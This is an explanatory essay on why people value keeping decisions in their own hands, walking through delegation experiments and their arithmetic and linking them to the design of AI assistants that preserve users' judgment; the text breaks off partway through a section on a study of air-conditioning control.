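# The value people place on keeping decisions in their own hands, and what it means for the design of AI assistants

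## What does it mean to value a decision right for its own sake?

People hand choices to doctors, fund managers, spouses and now AI assistants. They also keep choices that somebody else would probably make better. Economists and psychologists have studied both behaviors, mostly in experiments where participants can give up a little money to keep a decision or to hand it over.

Suppose a man has £1,000 to invest for a year, and two financial advisers have each recommended a different fund. He can't tell which is better. A colleague who follows the markets offers to choose for him at no charge, and he knows her record is better than his. He declines and chooses one himself. At the end of the year, his fund has earned £40 and the other £60. He would have liked the extra £20, but he would still rather have made the choice himself than have let her make it.

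The man held a decision right, which is the authority to make a particular choice and have it carried out. Accepting the offer would have meant delegation, which is giving a decision right to someone or something else, and the colleague would have been his delegate. A coin or an AI system can also be a delegate. A decision right has instrumental value insofar as it lets its holder obtain better outcomes. The man's right had negative instrumental value, because his colleague would probably have chosen better. The right's intrinsic value is what it was worth to him beyond any effect on outcomes.

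The intrinsic value of a decision right can be negative. *Choosing (not) to choose* (Freundt, Herz and Kopp, 2026) found that more than a quarter of participants would give up money to have somebody else choose for them. A positive value isn't always admirable, either. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) traces one version of the idea to Adam Smith's Glasgow lectures of 1762–63. Smith thought that a democracy of slave owners would never abolish slavery, because the owners loved domination and having everything done on their orders. The investor wants something more modest, which Freundt and colleagues call choice autonomy. It means making a choice that affects oneself, instead of having someone else make it.

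### The gain from keeping a choice

Freundt and colleagues give the trade-off a simple form. Let V(x) be what option x is worth to the person, judged by its consequences alone, and let π(x) be the probability, in the person's own estimate, that the delegate would pick x. Then:

G = B + d

B = max V(x) − Σ π(x) · V(x)

G is the whole gain from keeping the choice. B is the instrumental benefit, which is the value to the person of the best option minus the average value to him of what he expects the delegate to pick. The remaining term, d, is the intrinsic part, and it may be positive, zero or negative. If V is in pounds, G is also the person's willingness to pay, meaning the most he would pay to keep the choice. A negative G means he would pay to avoid having it.

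The investor thinks he has a 60% chance of spotting the better fund, so choosing for himself is worth 0.6 × £60 + 0.4 × £40 = £52. He gives his colleague a 90% chance, which makes her choice worth £58. B is therefore −£6, and he would let her choose if he had no intrinsic preference about who decides. Suppose she starts offering him cash to step aside, and he accepts only when the offer reaches £4. At that point he values the two options equally, so 52 + d = 58 + 4, which makes d £10 and G £4. His control premium is the £6 of expected earnings he gave up when he turned down her free offer.

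In Freundt and colleagues' set-up, B can't fall below zero when keeping the choice is free, because the person already knows what each option is worth to him and no delegate can pick one he ranks above his favourite. B turns negative for the investor only because the colleague knows something he doesn't. V therefore has to stand for the investor's best estimate, and the delegate's pick has to count as better informed. The same goes for a patient with a good doctor, or for anyone using software that is better than they are at the task.

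The £10 is a difference between two situations, so it might mean that the man enjoys choosing or that he dislikes having someone choose for him. Bartling and colleagues, who ran a delegation experiment in Zurich, split the intrinsic value of a decision right in the same way, into what a person gains from holding the right and what he gains or loses by being in the subordinate position. They could measure only the difference between the two.

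A single fixed d is also a simplification. Freundt and colleagues' general model lets the intrinsic term vary with the option, so the same fund could be worth more to the man because he picked it. Bartling and colleagues connect this possibility with the philosopher Robert Nozick's argument that a person gives meaning to his life by shaping it according to his own plan. They also found that doubling the stakes roughly doubled the intrinsic value, so £10 on a £1,000 investment is a poor guide to how the same man would treat his pension.

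### What can pass for intrinsic value

An observer who sees only that the man holds out for £4 can't conclude that d is £10, because he might believe that he would pick the better fund 95% of the time and his colleague only 75% of the time. His own choice would then be worth £59 to him and hers £55, so B would be £4 even with d at zero. He would behave the same way, but for entirely instrumental reasons.

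In that version, he is overconfident in his own skill and distrusts the colleague he would delegate to. The distrust may be reasonable if, say, the colleague earns a commission on one of the funds. Both belong in B, which depends on what the person believes. This makes d hard for an observer to measure, because people's beliefs about themselves and others differ a great deal and the observer seldom knows them.

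Attitudes to risk cause a similar problem. If the colleague likes volatile funds and the man does not, he has a sound reason to keep the choice even if her picks earn more on average. Economists account for a person's caution by comparing the certainty equivalents of gambles, not their average payouts. A gamble's certainty equivalent is the sure amount a person values exactly as much as the gamble. If someone is equally happy with £45 for certain and with a coin toss between £40 and £60, the toss has a certainty equivalent of £45 for them, although it pays £50 on average.

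Ambiguity is separate from risk. Many people who can live with known odds dislike unknown ones, and the man knows how he would choose but has only a rough idea of how his colleague would. Freundt and colleagues deal with this by offering participants two options that they have already shown they find equally attractive. If both funds are worth the same to the man, his uncertainty about her pick no longer matters to his returns. If he really does value the options equally, this also sets B to zero and so rules out overconfidence and distrust. Much of the quality of the measurement depends on that condition.

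The illusion of control is the belief that one's own involvement improves the odds when it has no effect on them. The investor would suffer from it if he thought a fund would do better because he had picked it. This belief would raise the instrumental value he sees in the choice, and an experimenter could easily mistake the increase for d. The evidence suggests the illusion matters little, at least with dice. In an experiment by Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy, fewer than 10% of people would pay to roll the die that settled their earnings. Bartling and colleagues cite this result and ran their own check, in which 91% of the participants who had held the decision right would pay nothing to roll. Picking a fund looks more like a skill than rolling a die does, though, so the illusion may be stronger there.

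Loss aversion is harder to classify. The man already has the decision, so giving it up may feel like a loss, and people tend to weigh losses more heavily than gains. Bartling and colleagues argue that people feel the loss of something only if they already value it, so loss aversion might increase the measured value but could not produce all of it. They also found no correlation between their participants' loss aversion and the value they put on deciding.

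The indifference method cannot rule out one rival explanation. A person may dislike letting chance decide which of two equally good options he gets, and a delegate who might pick either looks to him much like a coin toss. Freundt and colleagues say their experiment cannot distinguish this aversion to randomization from a wish to choose for oneself.

### Where the idea comes from

The usual starting point is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which argues that people should be free to live as they see fit so long as they do not harm others. Mill wrote that for anyone with tolerable common sense, his own way of laying out his life is best because "it is his own mode", not because of any merit in the plan itself. This is a clear statement of a positive d.

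Much of Mill's case is instrumental, however. He grants that custom is evidence of what other people have learned, but warns that their experience may be too narrow, that they may have misread it, or that a custom that suits most people may not suit a particular person. These concerns all belong in B. He adds that someone who follows even a good and suitable custom merely because it is the custom trains none of his faculties. He thought judgment, like a muscle, grows only with use. He also imagined automatons that could build houses and try legal cases, and thought that replacing even the imperfect people of his day with them would be a considerable loss.

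The muscle argument doesn't fit neatly into the formula. Practice in choosing has instrumental value because it improves later decisions, but that value doesn't show up in the outcome of the current choice. Mill's worry that unused faculties weaken is the main reason to build a judgment-preserving interface, meaning an AI tool designed so that its users still form and apply their own judgment. The wish to decide, d, is instead a motive that might lead people to use such a tool when a quicker one is available. Someone could have a strong wish to choose but get no useful practice from choosing, for instance if they enjoy picking funds at random.

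The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1987) took up the distinction between the two kinds of value in *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to the European Economic Association with a section on freedom's "Intrinsic Value versus Instrumental Role". The capabilities approach, which Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, judges how well a life is going by what the person is free to choose as well as by results. In a passage that Bartling and colleagues quote, Nussbaum holds that the central capabilities have value in themselves, not just as tools for further pursuits.

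The philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that this asked too much of people. He accused Sen of an "athletic" image of the person, in which a life is valuable only to the extent that people actively choose most of what is in it. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, reports this objection before defending Sen against it. People get many good things because someone else looks after them. If Cohen is right, a person whose d is zero or negative need not be missing anything.

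Psychologists came to the subject through the study of motivation. *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (Deci and Ryan, 2000) sets out self-determination theory, which holds that people have innate needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness (a sense of connection to others), and that growth and well-being depend on meeting them. Economists often cite the theory as a reason to expect a positive d, but the link is weaker than it looks. An innate need for autonomy is hard to reconcile with the many people who will pay to avoid choosing, unless a person can delegate a decision and still feel autonomous. Freundt and colleagues also found essentially no relation between what people would pay to choose and their answers to five standard questionnaire measures, including one of autonomous functioning from Deci and Ryan's work. Most of those questionnaires measure how much autonomy or control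 people feel they have, which could easily differ from how much they want.

Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003) brought these psychological needs into economics in *Introducing Procedural Utility*. They define procedural utility as the well-being people get from the processes they live and act under, apart from the results. Their opening example is a university department whose members agree entirely with a decision but resent it because nobody consulted them. The concept is broader than the intrinsic value of a decision right. A professor who wants to be heard may not want to decide alone. Procedural utility also includes the well-being people get from being treated courteously by a tax office.

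Frey and colleagues concede that, by definition, a pleasant process is just another outcome, and that economists have always allowed people to value whatever they like. But they argue that economic models in practice count mostly money and other tangible results, and that a separate name for the value of a process can be useful, as "transaction costs" was, even though those had always been costs.

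Their evidence comes from surveys. In Britain, Germany and Switzerland, self-employed people report more satisfaction with their work than employees do, even after adjustments for pay and working hours. In Switzerland, people in cantons with stronger rights to take part in political decisions report more satisfaction with their lives, and the effect is about three times as large for citizens, who can vote, as for foreigners, who cannot. Both findings are what one would expect if people valued having a say, but neither isolates d. Frey and colleagues acknowledge that the self-employed differ from employees in many ways that surveys miss, and that the freedom to be one's own boss could itself count as an outcome. Freundt and colleagues doubt that observational data or questionnaires can identify the intrinsic part at all, because almost every real choice, and every question about one, involves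 some instrumental benefit that varies from person to person.

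## How can an experiment separate the value of deciding from the value of the outcome?

In a laboratory, researchers set the payoffs, so they can calculate how much a participant loses by keeping a decision. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening used this in *The Lure of Authority* (2013) to test whether people keep a decision right when delegating it would earn them more. They recruited 504 participants, mostly students at two universities in Zurich.

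### A card game about authority

Participants played in pairs. One player, the principal, started with the right to decide and could delegate it to the other, the agent. Fehr and colleagues took these terms and the outline of the game from a model of authority in organizations by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole.

Each pair saw 36 cards on a screen and had to end up with one of them, which determined what both players earned. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, a red one paid the principal 40 points, a blue one paid the agent 40, and each paid the other player a smaller amount. The other 33 paid nothing, so a player who didn't know where the red and blue cards lay was better off taking the 10 points than guessing.

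In each round, the principal first decided whether to keep the right to pick the card or give it to the agent. Both players then privately chose a search effort from 0 to 100, which equalled their percentage chance of learning what was under every card. Effort cost 25 × (effort/100)² points, so an effort of 20 cost 1 point and an effort of 100 cost 25. Next, the player without the right recommended a card, and the player with the right picked one. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner drawn at random.

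Players who held the decision right and found their own best card almost always picked it, whatever the other player had recommended. This gives the player without the right less reason to search, because the player who holds it may ignore what they find. Delegation therefore makes the agent search harder and lets the principal search less. Whether the principal gains overall depends on how much the agent's blue card pays her. Fehr and colleagues varied that amount across four versions of the game. Their predictions assume that each player cares only about expected earnings and responds as well as possible to the other's effort.

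| Blue card pays principal | Red card pays agent | Predicted earnings if she keeps / delegates | Share of decisions to delegate | Actual earnings when she kept / delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 20.1 / 17.2 | 16.3% | 18.3 / 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | 20.1 / 17.3 | 13.9% | 19.0 / 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 23.3 / 24.0 | 35.5% | 19.1 / 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 23.3 / 25.6 | 42.7% | 18.4 / 26.6 |

The principal has the strongest reason to delegate in the bottom row. According to the model, if she keeps the right to decide, her search effort is 45 and her agent's is 35. If she delegates, hers falls to 25 and his rises to 55. The chance that at least one of them finds the good cards is about the same either way (64% and 66%). By delegating, she loses about 1.2 points because the pair ends up with the blue card more often, but she saves 3.5 points in search costs. Her net gain is about 2.3 points, and the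 agent gains as well.

In the two versions where the blue card paid principals 35, they should always have delegated, but they did so in 35.5% and 42.7% of rounds. Even in the version with the strongest incentive, 40% of principals never delegated. This is under-delegation, which means keeping a decision when handing it over would pay more in expectation.

The mistake looks larger in the actual earnings than in the model, with a gap of 45% in the bottom row. Principals who kept the right put more effort into searching than was worthwhile, and agents without the right didn't search at all half the time, although a little effort would have cost them almost nothing. Some of the gap may also come from who chose to delegate, since people who delegated may have played better in other ways.

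Pessimism about agents' effort seems unlikely to explain why principals kept the decision right so often. Fehr and colleagues asked every principal how much effort she expected from the agent if she kept the right and if she delegated it, then calculated what delegating would have earned her on those expectations. In the bottom-row version, 92% of the decisions to keep the right came from principals who expected enough effort to make delegation pay. The figure was still 75% on the pessimistic assumption that the principal would have stopped searching altogether after delegating. These figures are rougher than the payoffs because participants earned nothing for accurate answers about their expectations.

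More practice did not remove the pattern either. Fehr and colleagues ran a version with 50 rounds and a larger gain from delegating. The delegation rate rose over roughly the first half, then levelled off at an average of 56.5% in the last 25 rounds. By then, 44% of principals had settled on a decision that they never changed again.

### Why under-delegation isn't enough

These principals gave up money to keep a decision right, but they may have had a reason other than valuing the right. Fehr and colleagues favor the explanation that principals want to avoid the regret of being overruled. A principal who delegates and then finds the red card has to watch the agent pick the blue one, knowing that she would have got the red card if she had kept the right. If she delegates and finds nothing, she earns the same from the blue card but never learns what she missed.

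Among principals who delegated in one round, those the agent overruled were much less likely to delegate in the next. They were about as reluctant as principals whose round had produced only the 10-point card, although they had earned more. After the 50-round version, Fehr and colleagues asked principals to rate two situations that paid the same. In both, the principal had delegated and the agent had picked his own card. The average rating was 5.97 out of 7 when the principal had not known where the red card was, and 4.59 when the principal had.

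Fehr and colleagues also ran a version in which the player without the decision right could neither search nor recommend a card, so neither player could be overruled. Principals delegated 67.1% of the time, compared with 41.3% in a similar version that allowed overruling, even though delegating had a higher financial return when overruling was possible. The groups were small (14 and 16 principals), and the games also had different payoffs.

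A separate measure of regret is less convincing. Participants could accept or refuse a series of gambles with even odds of winning 6 Swiss francs or losing between 2 and 7. Each additional gamble that a principal refused was associated with a 12% lower likelihood of delegating in the two versions where delegating was profitable. But people also refuse such gambles because they dislike losses. Fehr and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that loss aversion can't explain how hard participants searched, but it may still help explain why principals kept the right to decide.

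If regret is the main motive, a principal might happily delegate as long as she never found out what she had missed, and she would put little or no value on deciding for its own sake. Regret doesn't explain everything, because principals still kept the right to decide about a third of the time when nobody could overrule them. Fehr and colleagues take this as a sign that some people may simply prefer to be in charge, and refer readers to the study by Bartling, Fehr and Herz for a proper test.

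A second weakness is that a choice to keep or delegate is only a yes or a no. If a principal turns down a gain of 2.3 points, an observer learns that something was worth at least 2.3 points to her, but not how much more. Her choice also depends on her beliefs, her attitude to risk and her feelings about the agent's earnings. Bartling and colleagues give this as their reason for not using a plain delegation choice.

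### Finding the point where keeping and delegating are equal

They had each principal state the exact terms on which she would be indifferent between keeping the right to decide and handing it over. At that point, the whole gain from keeping the choice, G in the formula G = B + d, is zero, so the intrinsic part d equals the instrumental part B with its sign reversed. An experimenter can therefore calculate d by finding a person's point of indifference and measuring B there.

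Bartling and colleagues used a simpler game than the card game. A principal and an agent face a project that has two possible versions. The principal likes one version at least as much as the other, and the reverse is true for the agent. Whoever holds the decision right picks the version and chooses an effort level, which is the percentage chance that the project succeeds. Only that player pays for the effort. The other player makes no recommendation and does no search that might be wasted, so regret at being overruled is much less likely.

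Before the players know who will get the right to decide, both state which version they would pick and how much effort they would make. These choices bind whoever gets the right. The principal also sets a minimum effort level for the agent. If the effort he chose meets it, the right passes to him. Otherwise, she keeps it.

In the first of the ten games, success pays the principal 220 points under her own version of the project and 190 under the agent's. Failure pays her 100, and an effort of e costs 0.01 × e² points. If she cares only about her average earnings, and the agent picks his own version, the two alternatives are worth:

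Keeping the right at effort e: 100 + 1.2e − 0.01e²

Delegating to an agent with effort m: 100 + 0.9m

The principal's best effort is 60, so keeping the right is worth 100 + 72 − 36 = 136 points to her. Delegating is worth the same when the agent's effort is 40, because 0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136. A principal who puts no intrinsic value on the right should therefore require an effort of at least 40 from the agent in order to delegate.

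Setting any other number could lower her earnings. Suppose she sets 60 and the agent has chosen 50. She keeps the right and earns 136 on average, when delegating would have earned her 145. If she sets 20 and the agent has chosen 30, the right passes to him and she earns 127 instead of the 136 she would have earned by keeping it. Her requirement affects only who decides, not the terms she gets if the right passes to the agent, so she gains nothing by exaggerating.

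This also takes the principal's beliefs about the agent out of the measurement. A principal who expects the agent to choose 30 and one who expects 80 should both answer 40, because the question is what effort would make delegation just good enough. An observer therefore doesn't need to know how good the principal thinks the agent is, whereas the investor's refusal of his colleague's help was hard to interpret without knowing how good he thought she was. The method also removes ambiguity about the agent's effort, since the principal compares keeping the right to decide with delegating to an agent whose effort is known.

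Suppose a principal sets the requirement at 60. Delegating at that level gives her expected earnings of 0.6 × 190 + 0.4 × 100 = 154 points, and her choice implies that she likes it no better than keeping the right to decide, which gives her 136. If she is neutral toward risk, the right itself must be worth the difference of 18 points to her, which is her control premium. She would refuse an agent with an effort of 59, for example, and give up about 17 points of expected earnings.

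### Pricing the two gambles

Few people are neutral toward risk, however, and the two alternatives aren't equally risky. At an effort of 60, the principal who keeps the right has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, after the cost of her effort. Bartling and colleagues call this the control lottery. The delegation lottery is the gamble she would face if she delegated to an agent whose effort exactly met her requirement. At a requirement of 40, it gives her a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100. Both lotteries average 136 points, but the delegation lottery is safer.

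A cautious principal who put no value on the right to decide would therefore prefer the delegation lottery and set a requirement below 40. If she sets 40, she must value the right, even though she gives up no expected earnings. A principal who enjoys risk would set a requirement above 40 even if she didn't value the right, so we can't tell from expected earnings alone who values it.

In the second part of the experiment, Bartling and colleagues therefore had each principal value both lotteries. They presented the lotteries neutrally, without mentioning the delegation game, and elicited the certainty equivalent of each. Their measure follows from the point of indifference:

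certainty equivalent of the control lottery + intrinsic value = certainty equivalent of the delegation lottery

For example, a principal might set a requirement of 50 in the first game. Her control lottery averages 136 points and her delegation lottery 145, so a calculation from averages would give an intrinsic value of 9. If she values the control lottery at 125 and the delegation lottery at 139, the intrinsic value is 14. The extra 5 points arise because she is cautious and the control lottery is riskier, a risk she accepted in the game to stay in charge.

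The case of the principal with a requirement of 60 is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend much on the pricing. Her delegation lottery gives her 190 or 100 points and her control lottery gives her 184 or 64, with the same 60% chance of the better result. If she cares only about her own money, she should prefer the delegation lottery whatever her attitude to risk.

The method also uses the effort the principal actually chose. Fehr and colleagues had found that people with authority tend to work harder than is most profitable, so a calculation that assumed the most profitable effort would have been wrong for many of them. A principal in the first game who chose an effort of 80 would later price a control lottery worth 132 on average, not the 136 that the most profitable effort would give.

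### What the ten games showed

On average, principals valued the delegation lotteries 16.7% more than the control lotteries, according to the 2013 working paper version of Bartling and colleagues' 2014 *Econometrica* study. In the first game, a risk-neutral principal with that difference in valuation would set her requirement at about 65, although 40 would maximize her earnings.

In each of the ten games, which varied the payoffs and the cost of effort, most participants put a positive value on the decision right. People who valued the right highly in one game also tended to do so in others. This consistency suggests a lasting preference, or at least a lasting way of playing the game, whereas a single high requirement could easily be a slip.

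Bartling and colleagues emphasize that the value people placed on deciding grew in step with the stakes. If being in charge were worth the same few points to people whatever the decision, an experiment with small stakes would reveal little about mergers or careers. A value that grows with the stakes is much more likely to matter outside the laboratory. Still, the experiment covers only a small range of stakes, and it would take a long extrapolation to conclude that a manager would give up a sixth of a firm's value to stay in control of it.

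The intrinsic value was also higher when the principal's interests lay closer to the agent's. This may seem odd, because a principal has the least to fear from an agent who wants nearly the same thing. It also suggests that the intrinsic value isn't a fixed quantity, since a fixed value wouldn't depend on the payoffs of the agent's version. This is a problem for organizations, because delegation is most profitable when interests coincide, and on this evidence that is also when people are most reluctant to delegate.

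### Loss aversion and the illusion of control

Principals start out with the decision right, so loss aversion could make them reluctant to part with it. Bartling and colleagues reply that loss aversion could increase the value of the right but not create it, which still leaves the size of that value in doubt. An experiment that gave the agent the right at the start, and asked the principal what she would give up to obtain it, would test this more directly.

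Loss aversion about money could instead make the experiment understate how much a principal values deciding. She might treat the 100 points that failure pays as her starting point. If she keeps the right, and only then, effort costs can leave her with only 64, which feels like a loss. If that loss weighs more on her in the game than when she later prices a neutral lottery, she will set too low a requirement.

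The illusion of control is more of a threat, because it could affect the game and then disappear in the pricing task. A principal may overestimate a 60% chance of success when it depends on her own effort. She would then set a high requirement in the game but later price a plain 60% lottery correctly, and the experimenter would count the difference as intrinsic value.

The illusion would have to be strong, though. To set a requirement of 60 in the first game without placing any intrinsic value on deciding, a risk-neutral principal would have to believe that her own effort of 60 gave her a 75% chance of success, since 0.75 × 220 + 0.25 × 100 − 36 = 154, and that the agent's effort of 60 gave only a 60% chance. Bartling and colleagues' check with the die makes so strong an illusion unlikely, although participants who have chosen an effort level and paid for it may feel more responsible for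 the result than those who have thrown a die.

### Remaining objections

The game is complicated because a principal has to choose her own effort, think about the agent's payoffs, and then work out which effort from him would leave her exactly as well off as keeping the right to decide. Mistakes in this calculation don't necessarily cancel out. If she forgets half of her effort cost when she sets the requirement, keeping the right looks worth 154 points to her, and she will require an effort of 60, the same as a principal who calculates correctly and values the right itself at 18 points.

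Random answers can look like a preference for keeping control. A principal who picked a requirement at random between 0 and 100 would choose 50 on average, and at 50 the delegation lottery is worth 9 points more than the control lottery. But the participants' valuations were correlated across games, which random answers would not be.

A consistent rule of thumb is harder to dismiss. Suppose that a principal asks the agent for as much effort as she would make herself, because this seems fair or because she already has that number in mind. In the first game she would set 60 and appear to value the right to decide at 18 points. If she used the rule in every game, she would look consistent across them. If the payoffs and effort costs doubled, her apparent valuation would double too. It would also rise with the alignment of interests. The gap between the two lotteries would be zero if success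 under the agent's version paid her 160 points, 18 if it paid 190, and 36 if it paid 220. So a person with no wish to decide could produce all three of the patterns that Bartling and colleagues report. Ruling this out would require testing whether the effort principals require from agents varies independently of their own effort.

Because the experiment has a second player, a principal who keeps the right decides for the agent as well as for herself. The value she puts on the right may therefore include a taste for power over him, or a dislike of his having power over her. The investor choosing his own fund has at most the second motive. The 16.7% therefore can't be read as the value of choice autonomy alone. Later experiments have tried to separate these motives by replacing the agent with a computer or the single principal with a team.

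The principal may also care how much the agent earns. Bartling and colleagues show formally that their measure allows for this, because such feelings affect both her requirement and her valuation of the lotteries. But this works only if she feels the same way in both parts of the experiment. In the game, the agent is a rival who would pick his own version of the project over hers. She may be more generous or indifferent in the pricing task, where nothing reminds her of him.

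The same worry applies to the whole method, because it infers the intrinsic value from the difference between two separate tasks. Anything that affects a principal in the game but not in the pricing task ends up in the measured value. This includes the wish to be in charge, but could also include annoyance with the agent, a feeling of responsibility for the result, or a desire to look decisive to the experimenters.

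People also value gambles differently depending on how they are asked. In a 1979 study that Bartling and colleagues cite, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott found that many participants chose a gamble with a high chance of a modest prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, then put a higher price on the one they had turned down. If something similar happened here, principals might overprice whichever lottery had the lower chance of success. In the first game, that would be the delegation lottery for a principal who chose an effort of 60 and set a lower requirement, and her intrinsic value would look too high. The effect is probably small, since the prizes in the two lotteries are nearly the same size, and it would disappear for a principal whose requirement equalled her own effort.

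The more recent method of Freundt and colleagues, with its two equally attractive options, avoids most of this arithmetic.

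## How much do people give up to control their own payoffs?

The investor who turned down his colleague's offer gave up £6 out of an expected £58, or about 10%. That figure depends on what he believes about his own skill and hers. Bartling and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing such beliefs, but other researchers have asked people directly what they believe, then let them choose whom to rely on.

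### Betting on yourself or on a partner

In *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler 2014), participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. According to the working paper version (Owens, Grossman and Fackler 2012), each participant, usually a student, was about to take a quiz of ten logic questions, and an anonymous partner was about to take a different one. The participant saw every question from both quizzes for 15 seconds each, which was enough to gauge its difficulty but rarely to solve it. She then estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would answer the question correctly when given a full minute.

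She learned about the bets only after this. In each of ten choices, she chose between winning $20 if she later answered a particular question correctly and winning $20 if her partner answered one of his correctly. The screen showed her two estimates but not the questions.

Suppose she gave herself a 60% chance and her partner 65%. A bet on herself is worth 0.60 × $20 = $12, and a bet on him is worth $13. If she bets on herself anyway, she gives up $1 of the $13, or about 8%. Her attitude to risk doesn't matter, because both bets pay either $20 or nothing, so even a very cautious person prefers the better chance. Her choice also doesn't affect her partner's earnings, unlike a principal's choice in the delegation games.

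The calculation is only as accurate as the estimates, so Owens and colleagues gave participants a reason to report them honestly. For about a third of participants, earnings depended on one of their estimates and a random number between 0 and 100. If the number was above the estimate, the participant got a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning $20. Otherwise, she got $20 if the answer to the question was correct. Someone who believes her chance is 60% does best to say so. If she says 70 and the computer draws 65, she keeps her own 60% chance instead of getting a 65% chance.

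Given these beliefs, people who cared only about money would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. With accurate beliefs the figure would have been 50%, because each question was equally likely to appear on either side of a choice, so the extra 6.4 percentage points reflect overconfidence. Participants actually bet on themselves 64.9% of the time. Owens and colleagues estimate that they gave up an average of 8% to 15% of their expected earnings from the bets.

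The gap between 56.4% and 64.9% probably overstates what the experiment measured directly. In the working paper, almost the same two figures come from different groups of people. The 86 participants who stated their beliefs were predicted to bet on themselves 56.3% of the time and did so 59.9% of the time. The 64.9% comes from a separate group of 22, who stated no beliefs and saw the actual questions when they chose. Owens and colleagues think that seeing the numbers on the screen discouraged the larger group from choices that clearly lost money. That may be right, but the 22 may also have had a higher opinion of their own chances.

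The 8% to 15% range comes from the larger group, and its two ends reflect two ways of reading the same choices, not a margin of error. Suppose a participant bets on herself when she is 5 points behind and on her partner when she is 15 points behind. She switches somewhere in between, and taking the midpoint gives her a premium of 10 points, or $2. Averaged over everyone, this rule gives $1.19. But it also assigns a 10-point premium to someone who bets on herself at a tie and on her partner when she is 20 points behind, although she gave up no money. A stricter rule counts such people as zero, and the average falls to $0.62. The bets that participants chose paid $8.04 on average, so these amounts are 15% and 8% of winnings.

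Under the stricter rule, the premium was unevenly spread. Of the 69 participants whose choices fitted a consistent breaking point, 45 had a premium of zero, 18 had a positive premium averaging about $3, and 6 were willing to pay to avoid relying on themselves.

Participants also knew less about their partners than about themselves, which could have discouraged them from betting on them. Owens and colleagues therefore told some groups how confident the partner was, and one of these groups also learned the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many previous participants had answered each question correctly. The average individual premium rose with the amount of information, from about 4 points to about 8 under the midpoint rule. But the gap between predicted and actual bets almost disappeared in the best-informed group, because a few people repeatedly bet on partners they had rated below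 themselves. With about 30 people in each group, this is weak evidence that ignorance about the partner had no effect.

### Paying to choose when skill makes no difference

People who bet on their own answers to a logic puzzle may be motivated more by confidence in their intelligence than by a desire to decide for themselves. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) used a task that required no skill. Fifty participants in London first made 120 choices between pairs of colored shapes, trying to learn what made some shapes better than others. No shape was better, so each pick had a 50% chance of being right. A right pick earned £10 instead of nothing in half of the trials, and avoided a £10 loss in the other half.

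For the next 120 choices, participants could delegate to an "artificial advisor", which they knew was a computer algorithm. The screen showed its success rate and its fee, which ranged from £0 to £10 and was due only if it chose correctly. In the half of the choices that involved gains, an advisor that is right 80% of the time and charges £2 is worth £6.40 on average (0.8 × £8), compared with £5 for guessing. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues set the terms so that delegating was the better choice half the time.

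Participants delegated 29% of the time. They kept the choice in nearly half of the cases where delegating would have left them better off, but delegated in only about 5% of the cases where keeping it would have. Delegating too rarely cost them an average of £0.71 per decision in the half with gains and £0.68 in the half with losses.

A second measure is the point at which a participant was as likely to delegate as not. For gains, the adviser had to be worth £8.15 on average, a control premium of £3.15 over guessing. Overconfidence explained part of this premium. At the end of the experiment, participants estimated on average that 57% of their own picks had been right. When Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues replaced the true 50% with each person's own estimate, the premium fell to £2.50. For losses, the premium was £4.18, or £3.53 after the same adjustment. These figures are much larger than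 £0.71 because they describe the most a typical participant would give up, while the £0.71 is an average over all decisions, including many where keeping the choice cost nothing.

Participants delegated just as rarely when choosing between losses as between gains, even though delegating might have spared them from blaming themselves for a bad choice. However, they never saw the results of their choices between losses, so they had little to regret. The experiment shows that the prospect of a loss doesn't by itself make people delegate, but it is a poor test of what they would do if they expected to see the loss afterwards.

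Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also conclude that people knew they were losing money by keeping control, because participants' estimates of how well they had delegated were right on average. But individuals' estimates correlated only modestly with their actual performance, judged against their own beliefs (0.38 for losses and 0.27 for gains). A person can also know that she made some mistakes without realizing that most of them were failures to delegate.

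*Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with no adviser and no fee. Participants in Paris repeatedly chose between picking one of two abstract images themselves and having the computer pick one for them. They had already learned through practice each image's fixed chance of giving a reward. When the best image on each side was equally good, they chose to pick for themselves about two-thirds of the time. They did so even when the computer's image always gave a reward and one of their own two never did, so picking for themselves could only lower their chance of a reward.

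In a second experiment, Munuera and colleagues had 36 people either choose between two images themselves or accept the computer's image. The better of the two images paid 75% of the time. As the chance that the computer's image paid rose from 75% to 85% and then 95%, people chose for themselves less often, going from 68% of the time to 49% and then 39%. The researchers estimated that the average participant would be indifferent when the computer's image paid 88% of the time, 17% more often than the participant's own best image. At 95%, 32 of the 36 still chose for themselves at least some of the time.

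Munuera and colleagues fitted learning models to each person's choices to explain the differences between people. For 33 of the 41 participants in the first experiment who usually preferred to choose, the best model added a bonus to every reward they got by choosing. This bonus works much like d in the formula G = B + d. For 28% of participants, the fit improved when the model also gave weight to the worst possible outcome of a free choice. These people became less keen to choose as the gap between the two images widened, although they seldom picked the bad one. Most of their models also included the bonus, so they seem to have liked choosing while fearing a mistake. This pattern doesn't show in the overall average because the other participants became keener to choose as the gap grew.

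The choices involved little real money, though. Participants received €40, including a €10 supplement for doing the task correctly, and the euro signs on the screen had no fixed value. Munuera and colleagues acknowledge that real payments for each success might eventually remove the preference in most people. The 17% was measured in these symbols, which people may give up more easily than cash.

### How the premium changes with the stakes

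Some electricity suppliers in the United States pay households for the right to switch off their air conditioners when demand is too high. A 2016 industry report found that average participation across 32 such programs was only 9.4%. *Taking a Load Off* (Korting, 2019) tested whether a dislike of losing control could be one reason for the low participation, using an experiment with Cornell students rather than real contracts. The students earned $1 for each word they found in a puzzle, and could buy an extra 30 seconds, which stood in for air conditioning.

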